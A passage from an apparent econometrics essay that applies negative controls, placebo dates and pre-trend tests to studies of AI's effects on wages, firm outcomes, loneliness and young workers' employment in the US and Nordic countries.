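As an exception to its first requirement, the definition in *Negative controls* allows the control to affect the outcome through the real exposure. Suppose computers raise pay by 15%, and 60% of pencil users have a computer, compared with 20% of other workers. Pencil users would then earn about 6% more on average, even without selection. As with the holiday app at the ticket firm, the remedy is to hold the real exposure fixed. DiNardo and Pischke did this by putting all the tools into one regression. According to Spitz-Oener, the other tools still had significant premiums in all three surveys, and including them reduced the computer premium each time.

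The second requirement is harder to meet for AI because people may select into using it for at least two reasons, such as having a job with a lot of desk work or liking to try new technology. A survey of AI users' pay could ask about digital calendars to detect the first kind of selection and smartwatches to detect the second. It would need both questions because many people with desk jobs have no interest in gadgets.

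Researchers often compare the two associations and treat a much larger one for the real exposure as evidence of a causal effect. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* (Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith, 2017) examines how errors in recording either exposure affect this comparison. Suppose half of all workers wear a smartwatch, and wearers earn 10% more purely because of selection. If a fifth of the answers about smartwatches are wrong at random, the measured gap falls to about 6%. A researcher with accurate software logs of AI use but an error-prone survey question about smartwatches could mistake the difference in accuracy for an effect of AI.

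### Workers and firms that adopt AI

AI users are not a random sample of workers. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review by Alex Imas updated in March 2026, cites a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. That difference alone could create a large wage premium for AI users. Suppose a firm has one manager for every four other employees, and pays managers $50 an hour and the others $25. If 60% of managers and 30% of the others use AI, users earn $33.33 on average and non-users about $28.13. The premium is 18.5%, close to the one for computers in Germany, even though AI has had no effect on anyone's pay in this example.

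The people who use AI most may benefit least from it. Imas describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 14–15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents resolved 30–35% more, but highly skilled agents gained very little. If skilled workers in the wider economy still use AI the most, a comparison of users with non-users will mix a small benefit from AI with a large difference in skill.

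Firms that use AI also differ from those that don't. In another study Imas summarises, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues used surveys of more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 to estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. They also found higher wages at firms that adopted it. Adoption was 45% among large firms and 24% among small ones, so a simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters would partly measure the advantages of size.

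To deal with this, the researchers matched the European firms to comparable American ones and used an instrumental variable, which predicts AI adoption but should affect productivity only through adoption. The strategy could fail if productivity was already growing faster at the kinds of firm that adopt AI, in both Europe and the United States. A placebo date would help check for this, because the instrument should not predict productivity growth from before firms began to adopt AI.

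Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, tried to make adopters and non-adopters comparable by matching. They used a language model to search 340,361 earnings calls for evidence that firms were using AI, and counted a firm as an adopter once its calls contained such evidence in two consecutive quarters. Future adopters were already larger than other firms, by about half a standard deviation in employment and around a fifth in revenue. The paper also describes them as faster-growing but gives no figure.

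One study matched 1,296 AI adopters to firms in the same sector that had never adopted AI and were similar in size, profitability, debt and recent growth. After adoption, employment at the adopters grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than at their matches, and revenue grew 1.1 points more slowly.

Rice and Guerrini report no significant difference in employment growth between AI adopters and matched non-adopters before adoption. But they chose the matches partly for similar growth over the previous eight quarters, and the test covers quarters from that same period. Matching on past growth makes the groups' earlier growth similar whether or not it would have stayed similar without AI, so passing this test is weak evidence that it would have.

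Rice and Guerrini acknowledge in their slides that a firm might start talking about AI just as it carries out a restructuring it had already planned. Its employment growth would then slow even if AI had no effect. Matching on past growth can't rule this out, but general talk about AI in earnings calls could serve as a negative control exposure. Some managers remark only that AI is on everyone's mind, for example, and the language model doesn't count such remarks as adoption. Rice and Guerrini could analyse firms that repeatedly talk this way as though they had adopted AI. If these firms' employment growth also slowed by about a point, AI use would be an unlikely explanation for the main result.

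The test would assume that firms planning to restructure are as likely to talk about AI in general as to report using it. It would also assume that firms that only talk about AI are not using it, though some probably are. The language model makes mistakes too. It agreed with human labels on 87% of 500 sentences, and most disagreements were on sentences where its confidence was moderate.

Rice and Guerrini also argue that the pattern changed after the release of ChatGPT. Adoption was associated with 0.3 points less employment growth before the release, which was not statistically significant, and 0.7 points less afterwards. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference between them is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5 points, so this is weak evidence of a change. The evidence is stronger for revenue per employee, which grew 1.4 points less among adopters before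 ChatGPT and 1.6 points more afterwards, a change of nearly three standard errors. Profit margins also appeared to improve after ChatGPT, but they failed the test for pre-trends in that period.

### AI companions and loneliness

Selection can also make AI look harmful. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. The survey covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

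Chatbots may make people lonelier by taking time away from friends or making ordinary friendships seem like hard work, but lonely people also have more reason to seek out a chatbot. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are already lonely, and 150 of them start using an AI companion, as do 180 of the other 700. A third of the group would then have an AI companion, as in the survey. Among users, 45% would be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users, so AI companions would appear to double the rate of loneliness even if they had no effect on anyone.

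This comparison could make a helpful chatbot look harmful. If AI companions ended the loneliness of 30 of those 150 people, 36% of users would still be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users.

One useful test is to measure loneliness before anyone in the study uses an AI companion, then see who starts using one. Later use can't cause earlier loneliness, so an initial difference between future users and non-users would be evidence of selection, much like the difference in death rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people before flu season. The researchers would need to record loneliness at the time, because people who feel lonely now may remember their past as lonelier than it was. They would also have to exclude people who already confide in a general-purpose chatbot but don't think of it as a companion.

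This test assumes that the early measurement captures the loneliness that leads people to chatbots. But someone might be content when the study begins, lose a partner six months later and then download a companion app. If many users are like this, the groups will look similar at the start and the study will pass the test despite strong selection.

Measuring loneliness on the day people download the app would capture the spike but could overstate the chatbot's benefit. Suppose 60 of the 150 lonely users in the example would stop being lonely within a few months anyway. Loneliness among users would fall from 45% to 27% even if the chatbot had no effect. If a smaller share of non-users recovered this way, a difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly include part of the users' recovery in the chatbot's effect.

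A second test uses AI homework help as a negative control exposure. Researchers would compare the loneliness of people who use AI only for homework with that of people who don't use AI at all. If the homework users were also lonelier, the cause might be something AI users have in common, such as spending more time alone at a screen. The test assumes that AI homework help doesn't itself affect loneliness, but it might if students stop asking classmates for help, or if finishing sooner gives them more time with friends.

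The homework test has a larger weakness, which is that loneliness has little to do with why students use AI for homework. The test could therefore find no difference even if loneliness were the main reason people sought out AI companions. That result would help rule out a general difference between AI users and non-users, but it would not rule out the most obvious rival explanation, that lonely people are more likely to seek out AI companions.

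People on a waiting list for a companion app would be a better control. They want the app too, perhaps for the same reasons as current users, but don't have it yet. If they were as lonely as current users, selection could explain the survey result. Researchers would still have to assume that people who join later resemble those who joined early, and that waiting doesn't make anyone lonelier. If the company admitted people from the list by lottery, researchers could estimate the effect of access by comparing those admitted with those still waiting, without assuming that early and late joiners are alike.

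## Young US workers and the trends before ChatGPT

Economists studying whether AI is eliminating jobs usually compare occupations by AI exposure score, which avoids the problem that workers and managers choose whether to use AI. But the occupations most exposed to AI have more graduates than others, and more of their work can be done from home, so the pandemic and its aftermath affected them differently. A comparison that starts in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, may include the effects of changes that were already under way.

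*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) makes the best-known comparison of this kind. It uses payroll records from ADP, whose client firms employ more than 26 million American workers. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. Records for a smaller set of firms go back to January 2018.

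### From payroll records to a 19% shortfall

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups, called quintiles, using exposure scores from earlier research. Those scores are based on ratings by GPT-4. The least exposed quintile includes cleaners and freight handlers, and the most exposed includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had grown at the same rate as in the others, it would be at 110% of its November 2022 level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is 19% (89/110 = 0.81).

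There was no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. Firms were hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations, but young workers already in those occupations were not leaving their jobs more often.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran a regression on the firms with records back to 2018, comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed quintiles. For ages 22–25, the estimate was −0.179, or about 18 percentage points less growth. They then held other characteristics of the occupations constant:

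| Held constant | Estimate, ages 22–25 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.179 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | −0.26 to −0.10 |
| Remote work | −0.152 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 | −0.19 to 0.01 |
| All three | −0.080 | −0.19 to 0.03 |

Controlling for education halves the estimate, which could make it more or less accurate. If the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, employers may have hired fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the control removes that bias. But AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach. The control would then remove part of AI's effect, as controlling for occupation might have done in Krueger's study of computers and wages.

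Education can't easily explain the whole pattern. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. Among occupations where more than 70% have degrees, it differed much less by exposure.

The study's headline figure is now measured differently. The first version, in August 2025, led with a 13% relative decline from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, and a later version put the decline at 16%. The August 2026 revision leads with the 19% shortfall, which is calculated without a statistical model. The three figures therefore don't form a single series, and on the new measure the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025.

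The firm-adjusted estimate became less certain after Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones. Under the first version's sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed quintile shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (a log point is roughly 1%) and is not statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed quintile held up, at 12.8.

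In their August 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the patterns descriptive and write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused them. The 19% figure can be accurate as a description even if AI had no effect, so only the causal interpretation needs falsification tests.

### The event-study equation and pre-trend tests

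The firm-adjusted estimates come from an event study. For each age group, it fits

log E(*y*) = *α*(firm, quintile) + *β*(firm, month) + *γ*(quintile, month),

where *y* is the number of workers a firm employs in a given quintile in a given month, and E(*y*) is its expected value. The *α* terms capture each firm's usual number of workers in each quintile. The *β* terms capture anything that changes a firm's employment by the same proportion in every quintile, such as losing a large customer. What remains is *γ*, the growth of a quintile since November 2022 relative to the least exposed quintile. By definition, *γ* is zero for the least exposed quintile, and for every quintile in November 2022.

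Suppose a firm has 100 young workers in the most exposed quintile and 50 in the least exposed in November 2022, and 81 and 45 in June 2026. The least exposed group shrank by 10%, and *β* accounts for a decline of that size in both groups. The most exposed group is at 0.81 of its old level and the least exposed at 0.90, so *γ* is log(0.81/0.90), or −0.105, a 10% relative decline.

The −0.179 estimate is for June 2026 and comes from a regression that leaves out the firm terms and compares whole occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran this regression for every month since January 2018, so it is also an event study. With or without the firm terms, the pre-trend test checks whether the estimates for months before November 2022 are near zero.

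Jonathan Roth showed in 2022 that such tests often have too little power to detect trends that matter. Suppose the gap between two groups of occupations would have widened by 0.4 points a month without AI. Over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026, that trend would create a false effect of 17 points, but in the 12 months before, it would have moved the gap by less than 5 points. With a standard error of 3.6 points, the same as for the −0.179 estimate, a test on those 12 months would detect the trend only about 27% of the time. Dette and Schumann applied their equivalence test to data from a 2004 study of policing and crime, and concluded that differences in trends too small for the usual tests to detect might explain its results.

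Using the test to screen studies also creates pre-test bias. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent econometrics, summarises Roth's finding that keeping only the designs that pass can make the bias worse. At the ticket firm, the gap between users and non-users went from 4 tickets to 5 in the base quarter and then 6, although the assistant had no effect. The pre-trend estimate is 4 minus 5, or −1, and the false effect is 6 minus 5, or 1. If the gap in the base quarter happened to be measured as 4.4 instead of 5, the same chance error would shrink the pre-trend estimate to −0.4, making the study more likely to pass, and raise the false effect to 1.6.

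*Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) points out that screening does not bias the estimate if the trends really are parallel. But the researcher doesn't know whether they are. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) offers confidence intervals that allow for the screening, but they rest on the assumption that trends diverge no more after the treatment than before it.

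Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed in 2023 that researchers put a number on that assumption. Let *δ* be the amount by which the gap between the groups would change from one period to the next without the treatment. Parallel trends means that every *δ* is zero. Researchers can observe *δ* before the treatment but not after it, so Rambachan and Roth limit the later values by the earlier ones:

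|*δ* in any later period| ≤ *M* × the largest |*δ*| in any earlier period.

If *M* is 1, no later divergence can be larger than the largest earlier one. The researcher reports the range of effects for several values of *M* and the value at which the range first includes zero. Readers can then judge whether divergences that large are plausible. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method to allow limits based on other measures of the earlier divergences, such as their average.

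A second version limits how sharply the trend can bend by requiring *δ* to change by no more than a set amount from one period to the next. If that amount is zero, the earlier trend continues in a straight line (*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, 2026).

### How much of the fall was already under way

The payroll study has a pre-trend that is visible without a powerful test. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment fell back to about its 2018–19 level by November 2022, and by June 2026 it had fallen about 17 points further.

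Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the decline after a pandemic boom should stop once levels return to normal. Levels seemed to be back to normal by late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years afterward, which on this view suggests a new cause.

They do not calculate Rambachan and Roth's bounds, but the rough version below uses their published figures and ignores sampling error. A fall of 13 points over the 29 months from June 2020 to November 2022 is about 0.45 points a month. At that pace, exposed employment would fall by about 19 points over another 43 months.

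| Assumed path without AI after November 2022 | Predicted change | Observed change | Left for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its 2018–19 level | 0 | −17 | −17 |
| Keeps falling at half the earlier pace | −10 | −17 | −7 |
| Keeps falling at the earlier pace | −19 | −17 | +2 |

The same data therefore support either a large effect or none, depending on what would have happened without AI. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the fall slowed slightly, to about 0.40 points a month. However, measuring from the mid-2020 peak makes the earlier fall look as steep as possible.

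Under the bounds, a limit of 0.45 points a month corresponds to *M* = 1, and an effect of zero becomes possible once *M* reaches about 0.9. The average monthly movement between January 2018 and November 2022 was also at least 0.45 points (13 up and 13 down over 58 months). But Rambachan and Roth's usual limit is based on the largest movement, not the average. If the whole rise happened in the first half of 2020, it averaged more than 2 points a month, and an effect of zero becomes possible once *M* reaches only about 0.2. A limit based on the first months of a pandemic is probably too loose to be informative, so the result depends heavily on which earlier movements are counted.

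For the third row of the table to be right, some other force would have had to start driving the decline just as the pandemic boom finished unwinding. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention disrupted schooling and remote work as candidates. But an AI explanation requires the same coincidence, because AI would have had to continue the decline at nearly the same pace from the month the boom ended.

In an appendix, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate how AI exposure relates to the share of new hires who are young, with 2019 as the base year. For each standard deviation of exposure, the share was lower by 0.48 points in 2022 and 1.06 points in 2025. Almost all of 2022 came before ChatGPT, so nearly half of the 2025 decline was already present. However, the estimate for 2018 was −0.43, so 2019 may have been an unusually good year for young people seeking exposed jobs. Measured from 2018, the decline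 is almost zero in 2022 and about 0.6 points in 2025.

### Older workers as a placebo population

Workers of different ages in the same occupation share many conditions, such as the state of their industry and whether they can work from home. If exposed occupations were doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, experienced workers in them should also have fallen behind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these workers as serving a placebo role. The estimates corresponding to −0.179 are −0.048 for ages 26–30, −0.014 for ages 31–34 and between −0.01 and 0.03 for the older groups, and none is statistically significant.

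With standard errors of about 0.03, these tests would almost certainly have detected a bias of 0.18. They rule out a decline of that size affecting everyone in exposed occupations.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue that older workers would not share the bias. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers stop all hiring for a year but lay nobody off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the 22–25 age band, and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the band shrinks by 25%. Every older band stays the same size because people ageing in replace those ageing out. A hiring freeze that treats all ages alike therefore looks like a loss specific to young workers.

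A partial hiring cut would have a similar effect. If employers in this occupation cut their hiring of 22-year-olds by 20% and kept it there, then after 43 months the youngest band would be about 18% smaller and the others would be unchanged. That closely resembles the payroll results, and the pattern would be the same whether employers were reacting to AI or to high interest rates. The placebo test can only detect causes that affect people who already have jobs.

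Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general slowdown in hiring could hurt young workers more in exposed occupations than in others. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so more people start them at 22 or later, and employment among 22–25-year-olds depends more on new hires. To check this, they looked at groups where exposed and less exposed jobs differ less in their reliance on new hires. They found a similar divergence between the two among 18–21-year-olds, though that sample is smaller and more volatile, and among 22–25-year-olds in jobs that mostly don't require degrees.

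This is a good answer if hiring slowed equally in all occupations. But Iscenko and Curto Millet claim that hiring slowed most in exposed occupations, for reasons other than AI. If so, 18–21-year-olds and people without degrees would also have fallen behind in those occupations. Answering their claim requires knowing why hiring slowed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared using AI to automate a task with using it to complement one's own work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes estimates of how often people use Claude in each way. The researchers included both measures and total use in one regression. Where automation was one standard deviation higher, employment at ages 22–25 grew about 10 points less. The estimate for complementary use was slightly positive and not significant.

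Complementary use is a rough negative control exposure. It marks occupations where AI is useful, so a general decline in office work should have affected them too. But complementary use may itself affect employment by leading firms to hire more people. The tasks people automate may also belong to routine jobs that were already losing young workers. Running the same regression on employment growth between 2018 and 2019 would help check for that earlier decline, because current uses of Claude cannot have affected hiring then.

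### Job postings, unemployment and interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet looked for the start of the hiring slowdown in 238 million online job postings. Using the same exposure quintiles as the payroll study, they found that postings for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply over the rest of the year. Employment would respond later, as people left and employers did not replace them. Postings for junior and senior jobs fell roughly in parallel, and the junior ones stabilised sooner. If AI were replacing mainly beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones.

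They also doubt that firms could have acted so quickly. In the two occupations the payroll study used as examples, software development and customer service, almost half of the decline in young workers' employment had occurred by June 2023. OpenAI did not release the business version of ChatGPT until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large American firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

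*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in monthly unemployment insurance records. It estimated the risk that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups would be claiming benefits. In the groups most exposed to AI, the risk started to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, became publicly available in June 2022, but it can't explain the rise in legal and office work.

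Unemployment claims are an imperfect comparison for the payroll study because people who have never had a job usually can't file them. To study new entrants, Frank and colleagues analysed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from the class of 2021 onward took highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the difference appeared before ChatGPT. This result is closer to the decline in hiring that the payroll study found.

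Early 2022 was an unusual starting point, however, because unemployment risk was at a low after the pandemic. It has since returned to about its earlier level, so some of the rise may be the end of a boom. That is also the most natural explanation for the payroll gap before November 2022. Even if exposed jobs began to weaken before ChatGPT, AI could still have contributed later.

Interest rates could explain the timing. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, about when postings started to fall. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile, but under 2% in the least exposed, are in information, finance and professional services, which they describe as especially sensitive to the cost of capital. They also use early 2020 as a placebo date. Postings fell more in exposed occupations then too, when generative AI could not have been the reason.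 In the payroll data, however, hiring fell less in exposed occupations during the pandemic.

The two sides tested the interest rate explanation in different ways and got opposite results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used earlier estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Exposed occupations were less sensitive on average, and controlling for sensitivity left the estimate at −0.178. But those sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries such as construction, which is highly sensitive. They may be a poor guide to how software firms or banks reacted in 2022, so the control could miss the effect of interest rates there.

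Frank and colleagues instead allowed the relationship between exposure and unemployment risk to vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Exposed occupations appeared to do much worse after ChatGPT's release without this adjustment, but the extra deterioration was no longer significant once it was included. This approach has the opposite weakness, because it could attribute an effect of AI to interest rates. Rates rose from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in mid-2023, so a variable that follows them looks much like one that marks the months after ChatGPT's release. The result shows that the timing doesn't separate the two explanations, but it isn't strong evidence that interest rates were the cause.

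Later data are more useful because interest rates have since fallen while AI has continued to spread. The payroll gap kept widening through mid-2026, which interest rates alone do not easily explain.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen conceded part of the argument about timing. Once they controlled for changes at each firm, the decline among young workers in exposed occupations became significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors probably explained at least some of the earlier decline. A 2024 start fits an AI explanation better, because firms had had time to adopt the technology by then. But it also means a comparison starting in November 2022 probably attributes to AI some changes it did not cause. The 2024 date also depends on the firm-adjusted estimates, which are the ones that weakened in the August revision.

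### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute much of the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who are not in the office, so they may prefer to hire experienced workers. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because the same occupations score highly for both, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, while electricians and janitors are near the bottom. Suppose remote work lowered the junior share of new hires by 5 points and AI had no effect. A regression that included only AI exposure would still show a false AI effect of roughly 0.77 × 5, or almost 4 points. If AI were the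 only cause, a regression that included only remote work would show a similar false effect.

When Lambert and Schindler estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either one predicted a fall of around 5 points in the junior share by 2025. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

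Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on the payroll data and found the reverse. For 2025, the effect of one standard deviation on the junior share, in percentage points, was:

| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.06 | −1.52 |
| Remote work | −0.32 | +0.59 |

The studies cover different hires. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and define "junior" by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by age. The two exposures overlap so much that the regression has to separate them using the few occupations that score high on one and low on the other. Differences in the data can therefore change which exposure appears to explain the effect, so neither result is conclusive.

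Jobs that can't be done remotely provide evidence that doesn't depend on dividing the credit in this way. Remote work should have had little direct effect on them, so they serve as a placebo population for the remote work explanation. Some of them, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist jobs, mostly can't be done from home but have high AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among jobs that can't be done remotely, employment of young workers still grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

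Lambert and Schindler also have direct evidence for their view. They matched firms whose mix of occupations made them similarly likely to adopt remote work and AI, then compared those that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 with those that did not. The firms that advertised these jobs hired relatively fewer juniors in 2023–25. But some research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that remote firms may also have adopted AI sooner, so the difference in hiring could include an effect of AI.

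The timing doesn't fit neatly with either ChatGPT or remote work as the explanation. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. That is too early for ChatGPT to have started it. Remote work had already spread two years before the decline, though perhaps the hiring boom of 2021 hid its effects for a while.

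### A placebo window in national survey data

ADP's clients are not typical of American employers, and the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but by 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's 95% interval runs from 5.5 points behind to 1.1 points ahead. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Researchers have also repeated the comparison with Swedish records.

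*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) used another national source, the Current Population Survey. It scored how much more of each occupation's work AI could do as it advanced from older machine learning to chatbots, reasoning models and agents. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by 8.2 log points (standard error 1.9) for each standard-deviation increase in the score. There was no significant change among older workers.

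They then ran the same regression on four three-year windows that ended before ChatGPT's release. The first window ran from late 2018 to late 2021, and the last from the third quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2022. For workers under 30, the combined placebo estimate was −0.7 log points, with a standard error of 2.1.

This is a much stronger pass than most. The test had about a 98% chance of detecting a bias of 8.2 log points, so by the Bayesian calculation in the first section, passing multiplies the odds against a bias of that size by about 40. An equivalence test is more cautious. It rules out only biases larger than about 4 log points in either direction (0.7 + 1.64 × 2.1), so up to half of the main estimate could still be bias.

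The choice of dates limits what the test can detect, however, because each window starts before the pandemic and ends after most of the recovery. The payroll gap would also look almost unchanged if measured only in 2019 and November 2022, even though it rose by 13 points and fell by 13 in between. The placebo windows are good evidence against a long, steady decline that began before the pandemic, but they can't show whether the fall that began in 2020 would have stopped in 2022. The effect in the payroll study is 17 points if that fall would have stopped and zero if it would have continued. Dominski and colleagues had a good reason not to start a window in 2020 or 2021, because the pandemic raised unemployment far more in the least exposed occupations.

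They also tested the remote work explanation. Controlling for the change in each occupation's share of remote workers barely altered the estimate. Adding a control for the level of remote work reduced it by up to half.

The decline was concentrated among young workers without degrees, and customer service representatives alone accounted for about a quarter of it. Computer and mathematical occupations, where AI's abilities had advanced the most, accounted for only 2%, so a slump in the technology industry doesn't explain the decline well.

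The estimate depends heavily on which quarter the data end in. For the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025, the decline among workers under 30 was 3.2 log points, with a standard error of 2.7. For the three years ending one quarter later, the decline was 8.2 log points. AI agents were spreading through workplaces at about that time, but employment across whole occupations rarely changes so quickly. Some of the jump may be sampling error, and two quarters of data are too few to tell.

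## Young workers in Sweden, Denmark and Finland

The American payroll study covers the clients of a single company. Sweden, Denmark and Finland have more complete records, because employers report wages to the authorities every month and economists can follow nearly every employee. Economists have used these records to check whether young workers in AI-exposed occupations fell behind, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States, and the results differ by country.

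### Sweden's two start dates

Farrahi and Enfeldt (2026), in *Sweden’s White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment*, report that since November 2022 registered unemployment has risen 45% in Swedish white-collar occupations and fallen 6% in blue-collar ones. Among white-collar occupations, it rose 47% in the quarter most exposed to AI and 10% in those moderately exposed. They stress that an economic downturn and higher interest rates came at about the same time as generative AI.

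The order of events may help to separate these causes. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, put both dates into one regression on 4.6 million job advertisements:

ln(postings) = *α*(occupation) + *γ*(month) + *β*₁ × RateRise × High + *β*₂ × ChatGPT × High + error.

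RateRise is 1 from April 2022 onward, ChatGPT is 1 from December 2022 onward, and High is 1 for the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. The *α* terms capture each occupation's usual number of postings, and the *γ* terms capture changes common to all occupations. RateRise stays at 1 after ChatGPT's release, so *β*₂ measures only the further change in exposed occupations. If AI caused their relative decline, *β*₁ should be near zero and *β*₂ negative.

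| Exposure score | *β*₁, from the rate rise | *β*₂, further change from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' preferred score | −0.127 (standard error 0.039) | −0.062 (0.038) |
| A score like the one in the US payroll study | −0.022 (0.043) | −0.096 (0.043) |

With the preferred score, postings in exposed occupations fell about 12% relative to others from April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. April 2022 is in effect a placebo date for ChatGPT, so the claim that AI caused the whole decline fails the test. The further fall after ChatGPT was about 6% and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11), but its 95% interval (−0.136 to 0.012) includes a ChatGPT effect as large as the earlier fall.

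The result reverses with the second score, and almost the whole decline falls in the months after ChatGPT, even though the two scores place 85% of occupations in the same exposure group. Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that their preferred score covers a broader range of AI abilities, while the other measures exposure to GPT-style models specifically. With either score, both coefficients become insignificant if the regression allows exposed occupations their own trend.

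The regression also treats the rate rise as a one-time change, although the Riksbank kept raising rates until September 2023. If the effect of higher rates grew over that time, *β*₂ would include some of it. Lodefalk and colleagues also compared postings in January–March 2022 with those in May–November 2022 and found that postings had not fallen more in exposed occupations than in others (the correlation was 0.04). They conclude that exposed occupations were no more sensitive to interest rates. If so, it is unclear why *β*₁, which they attribute to interest rates, is so large. The regression compares the months after April 2022 with an average going back to January 2020, so much of the gap may have opened before the Riksbank raised rates.

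One result favours AI over remote work as an explanation. After ChatGPT's release, postings in exposed occupations fell by a further 21% among jobs that people can't do from home, but didn't fall further among jobs that they can.

### The later fall in young workers' employment

Lodefalk and colleagues studied employment using monthly tax records from January 2019 to June 2025. They compared exposed and less exposed occupations within the same employer, much as the American study did.

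Employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 1.3% lower in the second half of 2022 than in the first half. Compared with the first half of 2022, it was 1.1% and then 0.5% higher in the two halves of 2023, 2.9% lower in early 2024 and 5.5% lower in early 2025. The decline in early 2025 was 4.9% for ages 26–30 and shrank steadily with age, while employment of workers over 50 was 1.3% higher.

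Pre-trend tests reject parallel trends for all six age groups. With 12 million observations for the youngest group, such a test will reject over differences too small to matter, so the size and direction of the earlier movements are more informative. Lodefalk and colleagues fitted a straight line to the estimates for 2019–21. For ages 22–25, the line rose by 0.07 points per half-year, while the later estimates fell. Measured against an extension of that line, the true decline would be slightly larger than 5.5%. For workers over 50, extending the line predicts a gain of 1.9%, more than they actually had, so AI may not have helped them at all.

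The direction of the line is weak evidence for the youngest group, because their employment had been moving up and down without a steady trend and the line explains only 2% of the variation in the earlier estimates. Comparing the later fall with the size of those movements gives better evidence. Across all age groups, the earlier estimates ranged from −1.6% to +1.3%, a spread of 2.9 points. The fall to −5.5% is nearly twice as large. The average effect over the whole period after ChatGPT, 1.0%, is well within the range of earlier movements, so the case for an AI effect depends on 2024 and 2025.

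### How to choose a placebo date

Lodefalk and colleagues also tested a placebo date of July 2022, between the first interest rate rise and ChatGPT's release. They argue that a decline caused by higher rates or an older trend should have appeared then, but that the sharp fall began only in 2024.

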